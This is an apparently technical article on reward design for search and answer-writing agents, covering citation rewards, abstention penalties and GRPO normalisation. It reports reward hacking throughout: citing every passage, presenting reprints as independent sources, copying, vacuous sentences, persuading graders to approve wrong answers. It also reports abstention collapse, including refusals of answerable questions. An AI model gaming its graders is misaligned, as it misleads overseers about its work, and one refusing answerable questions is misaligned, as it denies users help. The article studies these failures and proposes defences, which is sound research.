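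The larger CaRR agent satisfied 5.2 of about 10 rubrics per question on a subset of BrowseComp, compared with 4.0 for the outcome-trained agent. The CaRR agent still lacked connected, cited support for about half of what each question implied.

In one ablation on the smaller model, dropping the connection criterion lowered the average from 36.6 to 31.9, because the agent learned to find things that fitted isolated statements but had nothing to do with its answer. In another, extending the rubric reward to wrong answers lowered the average to 27.1, below plain GRPO. Early in training, when most rollouts fail, that reward gives some wrong answers a positive advantage. *Eval-RAR* also benefited from rewarding failed rollouts, but it rewarded only those in which the correct answer appeared in the agent's notes. When the final answer is wrong, rewarding evidence for part of the question seems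 much riskier than rewarding notes that contain the correct answer.

Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 reduced the average to 32.4. The method needs questions whose requirements can be listed in advance, so it suits synthetic puzzles better than open-ended requests.

### How citing everything wins

A coverage score can't fall when the agent adds a citation, so an agent that can't identify the relevant passages can maximize the score by citing all of them.

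*To Answer or to Abstain*, whose main subject is the reward for abstaining, includes a citation reward with a defence against this. A language model grades the cited passages for coverage, from 0 to 1, and for redundancy, at 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The training program standardises each score within the group, as GRPO does with rewards, and combines them:

$$A = 2\,z(\text{outcome}) + 3\,z(\text{coverage}) - z(\text{redundancy})$$

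Suppose four rollouts each answer the Curious question correctly after three searches. Each search returns five passages, so each agent has 15 to choose from. The outcome term is zero because all four are correct.

| Passages cited | Coverage | Redundancy | Advantage without the penalty | Advantage with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two needed | 1 | 0 | +3 | +3.58 |
| All 15 | 1 | 1 | +3 | +1.27 |
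| One of the two needed | 0.5 | 0 | −3 | −2.42 |
| One of the two needed | 0.5 | 0 | −3 | −2.42 |

Without the redundancy penalty, citing all 15 passages gets the same reward as citing exactly the right two. With the penalty, citing exactly the right two gets a higher reward, but training still reinforces the answer that cited everything and discourages the two that cited selectively but missed one of the right passages. The redundancy weight is 1, and it would have to exceed 1.73 for citing everything to get a negative advantage in this group.

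Standardising also removes information about how severe the redundancy was. If the second rollout had cited only one unnecessary passage and scored 0.25, its advantage would still be +1.27, because it would still be the only redundant rollout in the group. The paper's comparisons vary the abstention reward, so they don't show how well the citation terms worked.

CaRR limits the problem more crudely, by reading at most 20 cited pages. The larger agent cited 4.3 pages on average in the BrowseComp subset, so it doesn't seem to have approached that limit.

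MedAgent-R1 penalizes searches but not citations. Each claim gets the score of its best citation, so extra citations give an unsupported claim more chances to pass by mistake. Suppose the entailment model has an independent 5% chance of wrongly accepting each cited result. An unsupported claim then has a 5% chance of passing with one citation and a 34% chance with eight. If the answer is correct and the other claims are sound, passing the gate adds about 1.7 to the reward. Citing eight results instead of one therefore raises the expected reward by about 0.49, while the penalty for the seven extra searches is less than 0.09.

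By this calculation, the penalty is far too small to prevent the exploit. The trained agent didn't use the exploit, though. It averaged 2.8 searches per question, and removing the penalty raised the share of unsupported claims only from 4.7% to 5.8%. Penalizing each unnecessary citation would address the problem more directly, since an agent that has already made eight searches can cite all eight without further penalty.

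### Checking the reasoning between search and answer

The agent writes its citations at the end of a rollout, after interpreting several search results. If it misread one early on, grading only the answer may not show where the mistake began.

VERITAS, the method in *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), scores three links in the rollout: whether each query follows from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after each search reflects the results, and whether the final reasoning supports the answer. In the Curious example, an agent that reads the perfume article and then reasons that it needs Beyoncé's birthplace would fail the second check.

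Xu and colleagues found that the existing agents they tested mostly searched for what their reasoning called for, so they left that check out of the reward to save time. The version with both remaining checks adds 0.05 times the score for using retrieved information and 0.02 times the score for the answer. The answer check is a string match against the reasoning, so an agent can pass it by writing its answer there first, even if the documents don't support it.

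The weights are small because larger ones reduced accuracy. Using the rewards from the start also reduced accuracy slightly, so the agent trained on exact match alone for the first epoch, and the weights of the new rewards then increased to their full values over half an epoch.

Rewarding only the use of retrieved information worked best. It raised the faithfulness score from 0.608 to 0.697 and average exact match from 0.431 to 0.447. Xu and colleagues conclude that more faithful reasoning makes the agent more accurate, but the results on individual datasets don't fit that explanation well. On Natural Questions, faithfulness rose from 0.762 to 0.933, but exact match rose by only 0.004. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, faithfulness barely changed (0.349 to 0.354), but exact match rose by 0.042, the largest gain of the seven datasets. The reward may have helped in another way, such as giving the agent something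 to learn from when every answer in a batch was wrong.

A version of Search-R1 trained with an extra reward for correct formatting scored 0.436 on exact match, slightly higher than the ordinary version, but only 0.363 on using retrieved information. The agent often went straight from a search result to its next query without discussing what it had read. Rewarding correct formatting can therefore lead an agent to leave out the reasoning that a grader would need to check.

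### Six checks for independent sources

Three citations can all support a claim but together provide only one piece of evidence. The Cross-Source Evidence Grounding (CSEG) grader, which Zhao and colleagues published in October 2026, is designed to detect this. It scores answers using the checks from their Yuanbao audit. An answer's label $y$ is the number of the first check it fails, or 7 if it passes every check. The training reward is $(y-1)/6$.

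| Check | Label if it fails | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The main claim cites a real document on the right topic | 1 | 0 |
| At least two cited sources support the claim | 2 | 0.17 |
| The support comes from at least two independent origins | 3 | 0.33 |
| The answer acknowledges any conflict between sources | 4 | 0.50 |
| The answer reports agreement without exaggeration, or names which source takes which side | 5 | 0.67 |
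| If the sources conflict, the answer weighs their authority and date properly | 6 | 0.83 |
| No failure | 7 | 1 |

Suppose an answer gives 1945 as the date of an event and cites three news pages that all reprint one agency report. It passes the first two checks and fails the third, so its label is 3 and its reward is 0.33. If it cited only one of the pages, it would fail the second check and earn 0.17. The two extra reprints therefore double the reward without adding evidence. An answer that cited pages from two independent origins and handled everything else properly would earn 1.

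The order of the checks also lets an answer that overstates two independent sources earn 0.67, while an accurate answer based on one authoritative page earns 0.17. The first check doesn't test whether the document fully supports the claim, because Zhao and colleagues leave exaggeration to the fifth check. A designer who mainly wants supported claims would need to add a support check like MedAgent-R1's, or change the order.

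Zhao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to apply the checks, and it correctly labeled 83.9% of the answers in their benchmark. They then used it as the only reward for training a Qwen3-8B model, with no reference answers and no reward for correctness. The Qwen model couldn't search and learned only to write better-grounded answers from documents already retrieved, so the results apply to answer writing and not to a complete search agent.

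After 200 training steps, they tested the model on 512 questions, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader. The mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers labeled 5 to 7 rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers before training | 186 | 42 | 123 | 63 | 53 | 20 | 25 |
| Answers after training | 20 | 4 | 172 | 110 | 123 | 33 | 50 |

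After training, the number of answers that failed the simplest check, a valid citation for the main claim, fell from 186 to 20. Among the answers that passed, the mean label rose from 3.88 to 4.32. Based on a rough calculation from these figures, about two-thirds of the overall rise came from fewer answers failing that check. Training also increased the number of answers with several citations to a single origin, from 123 to 172. Many of these answers presumably had no valid citation before, so the increase is still an improvement, but citations to a single origin aren't cross-source evidence.

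The reward could also have taught the model to make its evidence look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues propose testing for this with an "honest ceiling" on the labels, which is 3 when all the support among the retrieved documents comes from one origin. A higher label in that case means either that the grader made a mistake or that the model presented reprints as independent confirmation. If the share of labels above the ceiling rose during training, some of the apparent improvement would be false. They don't report the test's result, so the size of the real gain is uncertain.

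### Fooling the grader

The training run with the CSEG reward made roughly 300,000 calls to the grader. If the grader has a consistent blind spot, the agent is likely to find it over that many calls. This can happen without any intent to exploit the grader, because GRPO reinforces whatever scores highly.

With citations, the result might be a page on the right topic attached to a claim it doesn't make, or a claim so vague that almost any page would support it. An agent could also put the conclusion it wants into the search query, so that the results resemble its answer. Chen and colleagues looked for the last two in MedAgent-R1 and found little sign of either. Its sentences named 2.3 medical terms on average, compared with 2.1 for the outcome-trained agent, and its queries were only slightly closer to its answers than before reinforcement learning. (Copying the source to gain support is a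 separate problem.)

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered school maths problems, graded its own answers without seeing the solutions, and was trained to prefer the answers it had approved. The prompt made the model answer without working through the problem first, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, it approved 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

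Zhou then gave the answers to graders that were not used in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each grader approved.

| Grader | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| The model itself, Llama and Gemma all agree | 43.8% | 55.2% |

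Other models, including larger ones, also approved more of the model's wrong answers, so it had not simply learned a quirk of one grader. Using the three-grader panel as the reward made the problem worse. The panel then approved 73% of the wrong answers, up from 41%, and the 14-billion-parameter model, which wasn't on the panel, approved 85%, up from 56%.

Making the grader write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was grading reduced false approvals to 1.2%, from 71.9% with a prompt that only told the grader to recompute the answer. This works only if the grader can solve the problem itself. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model graded computer programs, writing its own solution first made its judgements less reliable.

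These failure rates don't carry over directly to citation grading, because a citation grader has the easier task of checking a claim against a source it can read, and Zhou's experiment involved no searching. The remedy could still be adapted by having a grader first note what document [3] contains, which is McComb's county, population and founding, and only then showing it the claim that the singer behind Curious was born there. Zhou leaves answers that can't be matched exactly to future work, so the experiments don't show that the remedy works for citations.

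An agent's score from its training grader is therefore weak evidence that it has improved. Xu and colleagues used the same 14-billion-parameter grader for training and for measuring the use of retrieved information, so the rise from 0.608 to 0.697 could partly reflect the agent learning to persuade the grader. The grader agreed with a human on 46 of 50 examples, but those came from agents that hadn't trained against it. The accuracy gains for VERITAS and CaRR don't have this weakness, because they come from comparing answers with reference answers.

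Zhao and colleagues used a different model, Gemini, for testing. However, Gemini applied the same six checks as the training grader, and the Gemini re-scoring step that screened their benchmark also filtered the training grader's examples, so the two may share mistakes. Chen and colleagues went further, training with a small entailment model, testing with GPT-5.5, and then having two physicians check 300 claims. The physicians confirmed the large gap between the two versions of the agent.

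They also ran a test that doesn't require judging the text. They replaced the search results with results for unrelated questions and measured how far accuracy fell. The outcome-trained agent lost 5.2 points, so it had been answering largely from memory. The agent trained with the faithfulness gate lost 16.6 points. An agent can't pass this test by writing more persuasive citations, because the test measures only whether its answers change when the evidence does.

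## Setting the price of a wrong answer against an abstention

When a search turns up nothing useful, the agent should usually decline to answer. The designer sets how sure the agent should be before answering by choosing how heavily to penalize a wrong answer relative to an abstention. Rewards for evidence and citations lower the value of an unsupported answer, but they don't set this threshold. The threshold takes only a short calculation, but standard GRPO rescales the rewards in a way that can undo it, and some agents trained this way have ended up abstaining on most questions.

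### How sure the agent needs to be

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$. By the formula for EchoSpec's evidence gate, an agent with a probability $p$ of being right should then answer when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

| Cost of a wrong answer ($\lambda$) | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 50% |
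| 3 | 75% |

To make an agent answer only when its confidence is at least $t$, the designer sets the penalty $\lambda$ to $t/(1-t)$. For example, a 90% threshold requires a penalty of 9.

Exact match is the first row of the table, which is why abstention collapsed in agents trained on it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models in general face the same problem. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one, so developers who optimise for them select for guessing. They conclude that the main benchmarks need new scoring rules, because a few extra tests for hallucination can't outweigh the many benchmarks that reward it.

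The rule compares answering with abstaining at the end of a rollout, but a search agent with searches left can also keep looking. The rule also shows which choice the reward favours, but the agent may not learn to make that choice. As Yang and colleagues point out, training doesn't guarantee that the agent can estimate its own chance of being right.

### How GRPO cancels the penalty

Yang and colleagues proved that, in a group containing only abstentions and wrong answers, GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes $\lambda$ altogether.

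Suppose six rollouts attempt a hard question. Two abstain and four give wrong answers.

| $\lambda$ | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of an abstention | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.067 | 0.047 | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| 1 | −0.67 | 0.47 | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| 3 | −2 | 1.41 | +1.41 | −0.71 |

Tripling the penalty triples both the gap between the rewards and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. If $k$ of $G$ rollouts abstain and the rest are wrong, each abstention gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each wrong answer gets $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. Training therefore encourages each abstention more strongly when abstentions are rarer. For example, a single abstention among six rollouts gets an advantage of +2.24.

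The penalty doesn't cancel when the group also contains a correct answer, but groups without one can still change whether training favours answering or abstaining. Suppose the agent attempts the same question six more times and gives one correct answer, three wrong answers and two abstentions. Over both groups, it has answered eight times and been right once, or 12.5% of the time. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the threshold is 9%, so training should slightly favour answering.

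| Advantage of an abstention ($\lambda$ = 0.1) | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the division | +1.41 | −0.29 | +0.56 |
| Without the division | +0.067 | −0.117 | −0.025 |

With the division, training pushes the agent towards abstaining on a question that the designer wanted it to attempt. The small gap of 0.1 between an abstention and a wrong answer counts for more in the failed group than the whole value of a correct answer does in the other. (The same rescaling magnified the small bonus in *Eval-RAR*.)

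Yang and colleagues saw this happen with ordinary GRPO and $\lambda$ at 0.1. Within 50 training steps, their agent was abstaining on 61–79% of answerable questions. They fixed this by subtracting the mean but leaving out the division, which keeps a penalty of 0.1 at a tenth of the reward for a correct answer.

They then varied the penalty in runs that skipped the example rollouts. As $\lambda$ went from 0 to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, abstention on deleted-evidence questions rose, as expected, from 31.3% to 40.6%, 42.2% and 44.9%. Accuracy on the unaltered corpus fell from 24.7% to as low as 20.9%. The differences in abstention between the last three settings are small and may be noise, since another run without example rollouts, also with $\lambda$ at 0.1, abstained on only 32.5%. The penalties tested were also low, as a penalty of 0.2 sets a confidence threshold of only 17%. These runs give no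 evidence that a penalty of 3 would produce a threshold of 75%.

### Paying a fixed amount for abstaining

Another way to set the same threshold is to give a wrong answer a reward of 0 and an abstention a reward of $r$. Answering then has the higher expected reward when $p$ exceeds $r$. This is equivalent to a penalty of $r/(1-r)$ for a wrong answer, so a reward of 0.05 for abstaining corresponds to a penalty of about 0.053.

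An agent with that reward should answer whenever it is more than 5% sure. But when *To Answer or to Abstain* tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained from scratch, the agent refused 99.9% of the questions and got none right. With no reward for abstaining, it refused 1.7% and got 49.3% right.

The paper attributes the collapse to reward hacking, because refusing takes less work than searching. That is probably part of the cause, but the training program also standardises the outcome reward within each group before adding the citation scores, so Yang and colleagues' result applies. In a group of abstentions and wrong answers, a reward of 0.05 for abstaining has the same effect as one of 0.95. Nobody has repeated the experiment without dividing by the group's standard deviation, which would show how much of the collapse the division caused.

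A more selective reward for abstaining had a similar problem. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, found that ReSearch abstained on 3.65% of a small test set, compared with 18.75% for its base model. To reverse this decline, they trained a 3-billion-parameter agent with an extra reward of 0.5 for answering "I don't know" only when no rollout in the group was correct. The agent began to default to "I don't know", and its accuracy improved less than it did with the ordinary reward.

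The value of 0.5 can hardly have mattered. The agent receives it only in groups where every other properly formatted rollout scores 0, so after the division a payment of 0.01 would give the same advantages. (Rollouts with broken formatting score −1, which complicates this slightly.)

The remedy in *BAPO* is to change when the reward for abstaining applies, rather than its size. Early in training, the reward is off unless "I don't know" falls below 5% of responses. Once accuracy on a validation set has stalled for five steps, the reward is turned on for most questions. It stays off for any question on which the eight rollouts give four or more different answers, because Liu and colleagues take such variety as a sign that the model is still exploring. They report a better balance of accuracy and answer precision, with no loss of average accuracy. The exception is questionable, though, because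 rollouts that all disagree are often guesses, and a user would most want the agent to abstain when it is guessing.

### Starting from demonstrations

A model that can already search is less likely to collapse. *To Answer or to Abstain* repeated its experiments with fixed rewards after fine-tuning the model on 5,000 successful rollouts from a larger model. The results below are averages over three datasets of multi-step questions.

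| Payment for abstaining | Accuracy | Abstained | Answer precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| 0.6 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% |

The agent now trades accuracy for precision, but it doesn't follow the thresholds closely. Raising the threshold by the first 0.2 lowered accuracy by 6.4 points, while raising it by another 0.6 lowered accuracy by only 6.2 more.

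The agent rewarded 0.2 for abstaining abstained on about 23 more questions in every hundred than the agent rewarded nothing, and gave about 6 fewer correct answers. It therefore abstained on questions it had roughly a 28% chance of getting right, when it should have answered any with a chance above 20%. At a reward of 0.8, the agent should have answered only when it was at least 80% sure, but 74.7% of its answers were right. A designer would expect agents to abstain too often at the low reward and too rarely at the high one if the size of the reward had little effect on training. These comparisons are between separately trained agents, so the percentages are rough.

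### A different payment for each question

The paper's own method, AWA-RL, pays more for abstaining on hard questions than on easy ones. Before the abstention training begins, an ordinary agent attempts every training question, and the program records its success rate $p$, counting anything below 5% as 5%. The payment for abstaining on that question is

$$r = 1 - p^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the paper calls the "courage" factor. A lower value makes abstaining less attractive. If the ordinary agent gets a question right a quarter of the time, abstaining on it earns 0.75 when $\gamma$ is 1, but only 0.24 when $\gamma$ is 0.2.

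The paper describes the balance as a comparison between $p^\gamma$ and $1-p^\gamma$. But an agent that answers earns 1 with probability $p$, not $p^\gamma$, so the break-even point is where

$$p = 1 - p^{\gamma}$$

For $\gamma$ = 1, that is a success rate of 0.5. For $\gamma$ = 0.2, the setting that worked best, it is about 0.245. By the paper's comparison, the break-even point for $\gamma$ = 0.2 would be about 0.03, which is below the 5% floor, so no question would be hard enough to favour abstaining.

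This abstention reward depends on the question, not on what the agent found in a particular rollout. Suppose the ordinary agent answers a question correctly 80% of the time, because the right article usually comes up in the first search. With $\gamma$ at 0.2, the reward for abstaining is 0.04. If the search fails this time, guessing still has the higher expected reward whenever the agent's chance of being right is above 4%, even though it has no evidence. EchoSpec's gate handles this case better because it depends on what the search returned.

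During training, AWA-RL also adjusts the rewards for abstaining. The target abstention rate is the average of $1-p^\gamma$ over a batch of questions. If the agent abstains more often than that, AWA-RL lowers all the abstention rewards, down to −1 if the agent abstains on every question. If the agent abstains less often, AWA-RL raises them, up to 1 if it never abstains.

Suppose the target abstention rate is 25% and the reward for abstaining on a question starts at 0.24. If the agent abstains on 62.5% of the batch, halfway between the target and 100%, the reward drops halfway to −1, to −0.38. If it abstains on 12.5%, halfway between the target and zero, the reward rises halfway to 1, to 0.62. To avoid reacting to random variation, the program uses a running average of the abstention rate and changes the rewards in steps.

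This correction probably does more than the formula for $r$ to prevent a collapse. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the abstention reward in a failed group but keeps its sign. Once the reward falls below 0, an abstention scores worse than a wrong answer. In the group of two abstentions and four wrong answers, each abstention then gets −1.41 and each wrong answer +0.71, so training pushes the agent back towards answering. The sign alone is enough to hold the abstention rate near its target. The drawback is that training encourages wrong answers whenever the abstention reward is negative.

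After the demonstrations, AWA-RL with $\gamma$ at 0.2 abstained on 19.2% of questions. Compared with the same training with no reward for abstaining, accuracy fell from 55.2% to 52.9% and answer precision rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, which means 23 fewer correct answers and 157 fewer wrong ones per thousand questions. AWA-RL also did substantially better than a fixed reward of 0.2, which left about as many wrong answers (27.3% of questions, against 27.9% for AWA-RL) but gave 41 fewer correct ones per thousand.

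All of the lost accuracy came from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it fell by 8.3 points. Without the reward for abstaining, the agent had answered 59.1% of that dataset's questions correctly, but with the reward it abstained on 34.1% of them. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three datasets, it had answered 39.2% correctly without the reward and abstained on only 13.7% with it. How often the agent abstains therefore doesn't simply depend on how hard the questions are.

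### Testing AWA-RL on deleted evidence

The AWA-RL tests used only answerable questions, so they can't show whether the agent detects when the evidence doesn't exist. Yang and colleagues ran the released agent on questions whose evidence they had deleted, and it never abstained.

This apparently complete failure occurred under quite different conditions from those in *To Answer or to Abstain*, which allowed up to 20 turns and returned five passages per search. Yang and colleagues kept the agent's own prompt, which permits a refusal, but allowed only four searches with three passages each. In the half of the test set that they examined in detail, the agent requested a fifth search in 59.6% of runs and so never gave a final answer. It exceeded the length limit for a turn in another 13.6% and guessed wrongly in the remaining 26.8%.

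Even with a higher limit of eight searches, the agent still abstained on only about 0.5% of the deleted-evidence questions. It used an average of only 4.3 searches on the unaltered corpus, so the limit probably wasn't what stopped it from abstaining there.

How Yang and colleagues counted abstentions may also have affected the results. AWA-RL's prompt tells the agent to refuse with the words "not enough information". Their program searched for phrases such as "I do not know" and "insufficient information", and the examples they give don't include AWA-RL's wording. If the program missed that wording, it would have counted refusals as wrong answers.

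The results on ordinary questions suggest that something other than the missing evidence caused the zero abstention rate on deleted evidence. Yang and colleagues found that the agent refused 0.2–1.1% of the questions in standard datasets, while the AWA-RL paper reports between 9.7% and 34.1% for three of those datasets. Since abstentions had nearly disappeared even on ordinary questions, the zero is weak evidence of how AWA-RL behaves under the conditions it was trained for. Running it with 20 turns, five passages and a check for its own refusal phrase would show whether it abstains under those conditions.

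### EchoSpec's abstentions

EchoSpec trains the agent on questions whose supporting evidence has been deleted. One test question asks for Colin Kaepernick's preferred childhood nickname after the passage that states it has been removed. The agent trained on exact match invented a nickname, while the EchoSpec agent made three different searches, found no answer and abstained.

It doesn't do this reliably. The table gives the share of questions on which each model abstained.

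| | Before training, evidence deleted | Exact match, evidence deleted | EchoSpec, evidence deleted | EchoSpec, evidence intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2% | 1.4% | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 52.5% | 25.0% |

EchoSpec avoids the collapse that exact match causes, but the Qwen agent still answers more than 60% of questions that have no evidence. It abstains only 9.8 points more often when the evidence is missing than when it is there. This gap is at the top of the 5-to-10-point range for models that Yang and colleagues tested earlier, so the training mostly preserved a general tendency to abstain. The Llama agent learned to tell the two cases apart much better, with a 27.5-point gap, though that result comes from a single training run.

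The abstentions on answerable questions may look excessive for a penalty of 0.1. The $\lambda$ rule gives a threshold of 9%, or 29% when the agent hasn't found the primary passage. But those figures assume that the passage exists, and the agent can't know that. Let $q$ be the probability that the evidence has been deleted, given that the agent hasn't found it, and $s$ the probability that its answer would be correct. Abstaining earns $q$ on average, because it pays 1 if the evidence is gone and 0 otherwise. A correct answer without the passage earns 0.25 and a wrong one costs 0.1, so answering pays when

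$$s > \frac{q + 0.1}{0.35}$$

If $q$ is 0, the threshold is again 29%. It rises to 64% if $q$ is one in eight, and to 100% at one in four. About one in eight of EchoSpec's training rollouts had the evidence deleted, and the share must be higher among rollouts that failed to find it. The reward therefore favors abstaining nearly every time the agent doesn't find the passage. A designer who copies these values to get the 9% threshold will get a far more cautious agent than that figure suggests.

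The penalty still matters in the full method. When Yang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0 and kept everything else the same, abstention when evidence had been deleted fell from 37.6% to 20.6%, and answer precision on ordinary datasets fell from 47.1% to 42.3%.

An agent can raise its precision by answering better or by skipping hard questions, and Yang and colleagues report enough data to estimate each effect. Across the seven ordinary datasets, EchoSpec's Qwen agent answered 74.2% of the questions and got 46.4% of those right. Search-R1 got 43.6% right on the questions that agent chose to answer, compared with about 38% on the full set. Roughly two-thirds of EchoSpec's advantage in precision therefore came from choosing which questions to answer, and the rest came from answering them better.

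Search-R1 would have answered 22.1% of the skipped questions correctly. Whether skipping them was a good decision depends on the application. At a penalty of 0.1 per wrong answer, guessing on all of them would have scored higher than skipping them, but this stops being true at a penalty of about 0.28. The penalty would be 1 for a service where a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, so skipping them would be better there.

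### Changing the mix of training questions

Besides the rewards, a designer can change how many training questions have no answer. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, the effect depended heavily on whether the agent began with demonstrations. When 30% of training questions were unanswerable and abstaining received no special reward, an agent trained from scratch abstained on 52.2% of test questions, while one that began with demonstrations abstained on 1.8%.

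*Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) varied both the rewards and the mix in a task that involves no searching. A 3-billion-parameter model receives photographs, voice clips and text about four people, and has to answer a question about someone who may not be among them. Training with three different sets of rewards gave overall accuracies of 24.4%, 30.1% and 34.1%, counting correct abstentions as well as correct answers, all below the untrained model's 36.7%. The best of the three sets gave a reward of 1 for a correct abstention and a penalty of 0.5 for each kind of mistake.

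The mix of answerable and unanswerable training questions had a larger effect. Raising the unanswerable share from zero to about half increased correct abstentions from 0.6% to 63.0%, but it also cut correct answers to answerable questions from 43.0% to 24.3%, below the untrained model's 34.0%.

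## How rewards for supported sentences can make answers worse

A model rewarded for supported sentences can raise its share of them without improving its answers, by copying the passages, writing less, writing sentences with too little content to be wrong, or refusing to answer. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models on such a reward in *Copying Is Not Grounding* and found all four behaviors.

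The models each get a question with one to five fixed passages and write a long answer from them. They do not search, so the results apply to the step where a search agent writes its answer. A 7-billion-parameter checker estimates the probability that the passages support each sentence. A sentence counts as supported if that probability is at least 50%, and the reward is the share of supported sentences in the answer.

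### Why the reward pays for copying

The passages almost always support a sentence that the model has lifted from them. Pham and colleagues count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words lie in runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages. Let $\rho$ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, $s_c$ the share of those that the checker accepts, and $s_a$ the share that it accepts among the sentences the model wrote itself. The reward is then

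$$R = \rho s_c + (1-\rho)s_a = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

Suppose the checker accepts 80% of the sentences the model writes itself and 95% of those it copies. If the share of copied sentences goes from 30% to 70%, the reward rises from 0.845 to 0.905, even though the model's own writing is no better. If the copied share stayed at 30%, the acceptance rate for the model's own sentences would have to rise from 80% to about 89% to produce the same increase.

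The checker is right to accept copied sentences more often, because they contain fewer errors. On ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions that need long answers, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. Human labels on 131,087 sentences from another dataset, RAGTruth, show error rates of 12.2% for sentences that weren't copied and 1.9% for those that were. But copied sentences are accurate because whoever wrote the passage got them right, so rewarding them doesn't teach the model to write accurate sentences.

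Choosing answers by reward increases copying even before any training. When Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question and picked the one with the highest reward, the copied share went up for every model and every dataset they tried.

### What the models learned instead

Pham and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on this reward alone. On ASQA, the reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 out of 100. The share of words in copied runs rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. By the end, 81% of the answers contained no sentence of the model's own. Exact match, which for ASQA counts the reference short answers that appear in the text, fell from 45.5 to 27.6.

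They then tried two common defences and DPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer in a pair, here the one with the higher reward.

| Training | Reward | Copied words | Length (words) | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
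| GRPO with a KL and a copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

A sentence is empty (or *vacuous*) if the checker accepts it given only the question. An example is "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The table gives the share of empty sentences among the supported sentences that the model wrote itself.

The KL penalty is the standard way to stop a model from drifting too far during training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence takes the answers the trained model now writes and averages the logarithm of how much likelier each has become since training began. The training program multiplies this by a coefficient $\beta$ and subtracts it from the reward. In theory, the best policy under this objective gives an answer $y$ the probability

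$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

If two answers start out equally likely and earn rewards of 1 and 0.8, the first ends up about 148 times as likely as the second when $\beta$ is 0.04, the value in these experiments, and 1.65 times as likely when $\beta$ is 0.4. (GRPO rescales its rewards, so the real numbers differ.) A stronger penalty holds back both answers that earned the extra 0.2 by careful writing and answers that earned it by copying, because the formula doesn't account for how a reward was earned.

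With the penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals more than doubled. Qwen3.5-4B did worse, with its average refusal rate across five datasets rising from 5.3% to 43.9%.

The copy penalty is proportional to the share of words copied and is large enough to cancel the advantage of copying in the formula for $R$. With the penalty, the model copied less but refused almost two-thirds of the questions. Its reward was still 92.0, so the checker cannot have rejected most refusals. This reward accidentally gives a refusal the same score as a perfect answer, whereas a designer who sets an explicit reward for abstaining chooses its value.

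Many of the refusals were wrong. One question was about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, and according to the passage, the state doesn't tax California Lottery winnings but does tax winnings from elsewhere. Qwen3.5-4B, when trained with either penalty, replied that the passages did not contain the answer. Across all models and datasets, 47.2% of the refusals by models trained with the copy penalty were on questions that the passages answered at least in part.

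Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut under plain GRPO, a template whose most common sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward was 99.8, with an exact match of 0.5. Its copied share fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, so a developer watching only for copying would have seen an improvement.

### Authored-sentence credit

Part of the problem is that GRPO gives every sentence the advantage of its whole answer. Pham and colleagues counted which sentences this would encourage in answers from the untrained models. Among sentences whose answers had a nonzero advantage, GRPO would have encouraged 75.5% of the supported, non-empty sentences that the models wrote themselves, 72.0% of the copied sentences and 58.8% of the empty ones.

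Their remedy, authored-sentence credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- Less than half of it is copied.
- The checker does not accept it from the question alone.
- The checker accepts it from the passages.

A sentence that passes all three tests earns $1 - \ln p/\ln 0.5$, where $p$ is the checker's probability that the sentence is supported. This reward is 0 when $p$ is 50%, about 0.85 at 90% and 1 at 100%. A sentence that fails any test earns 0.

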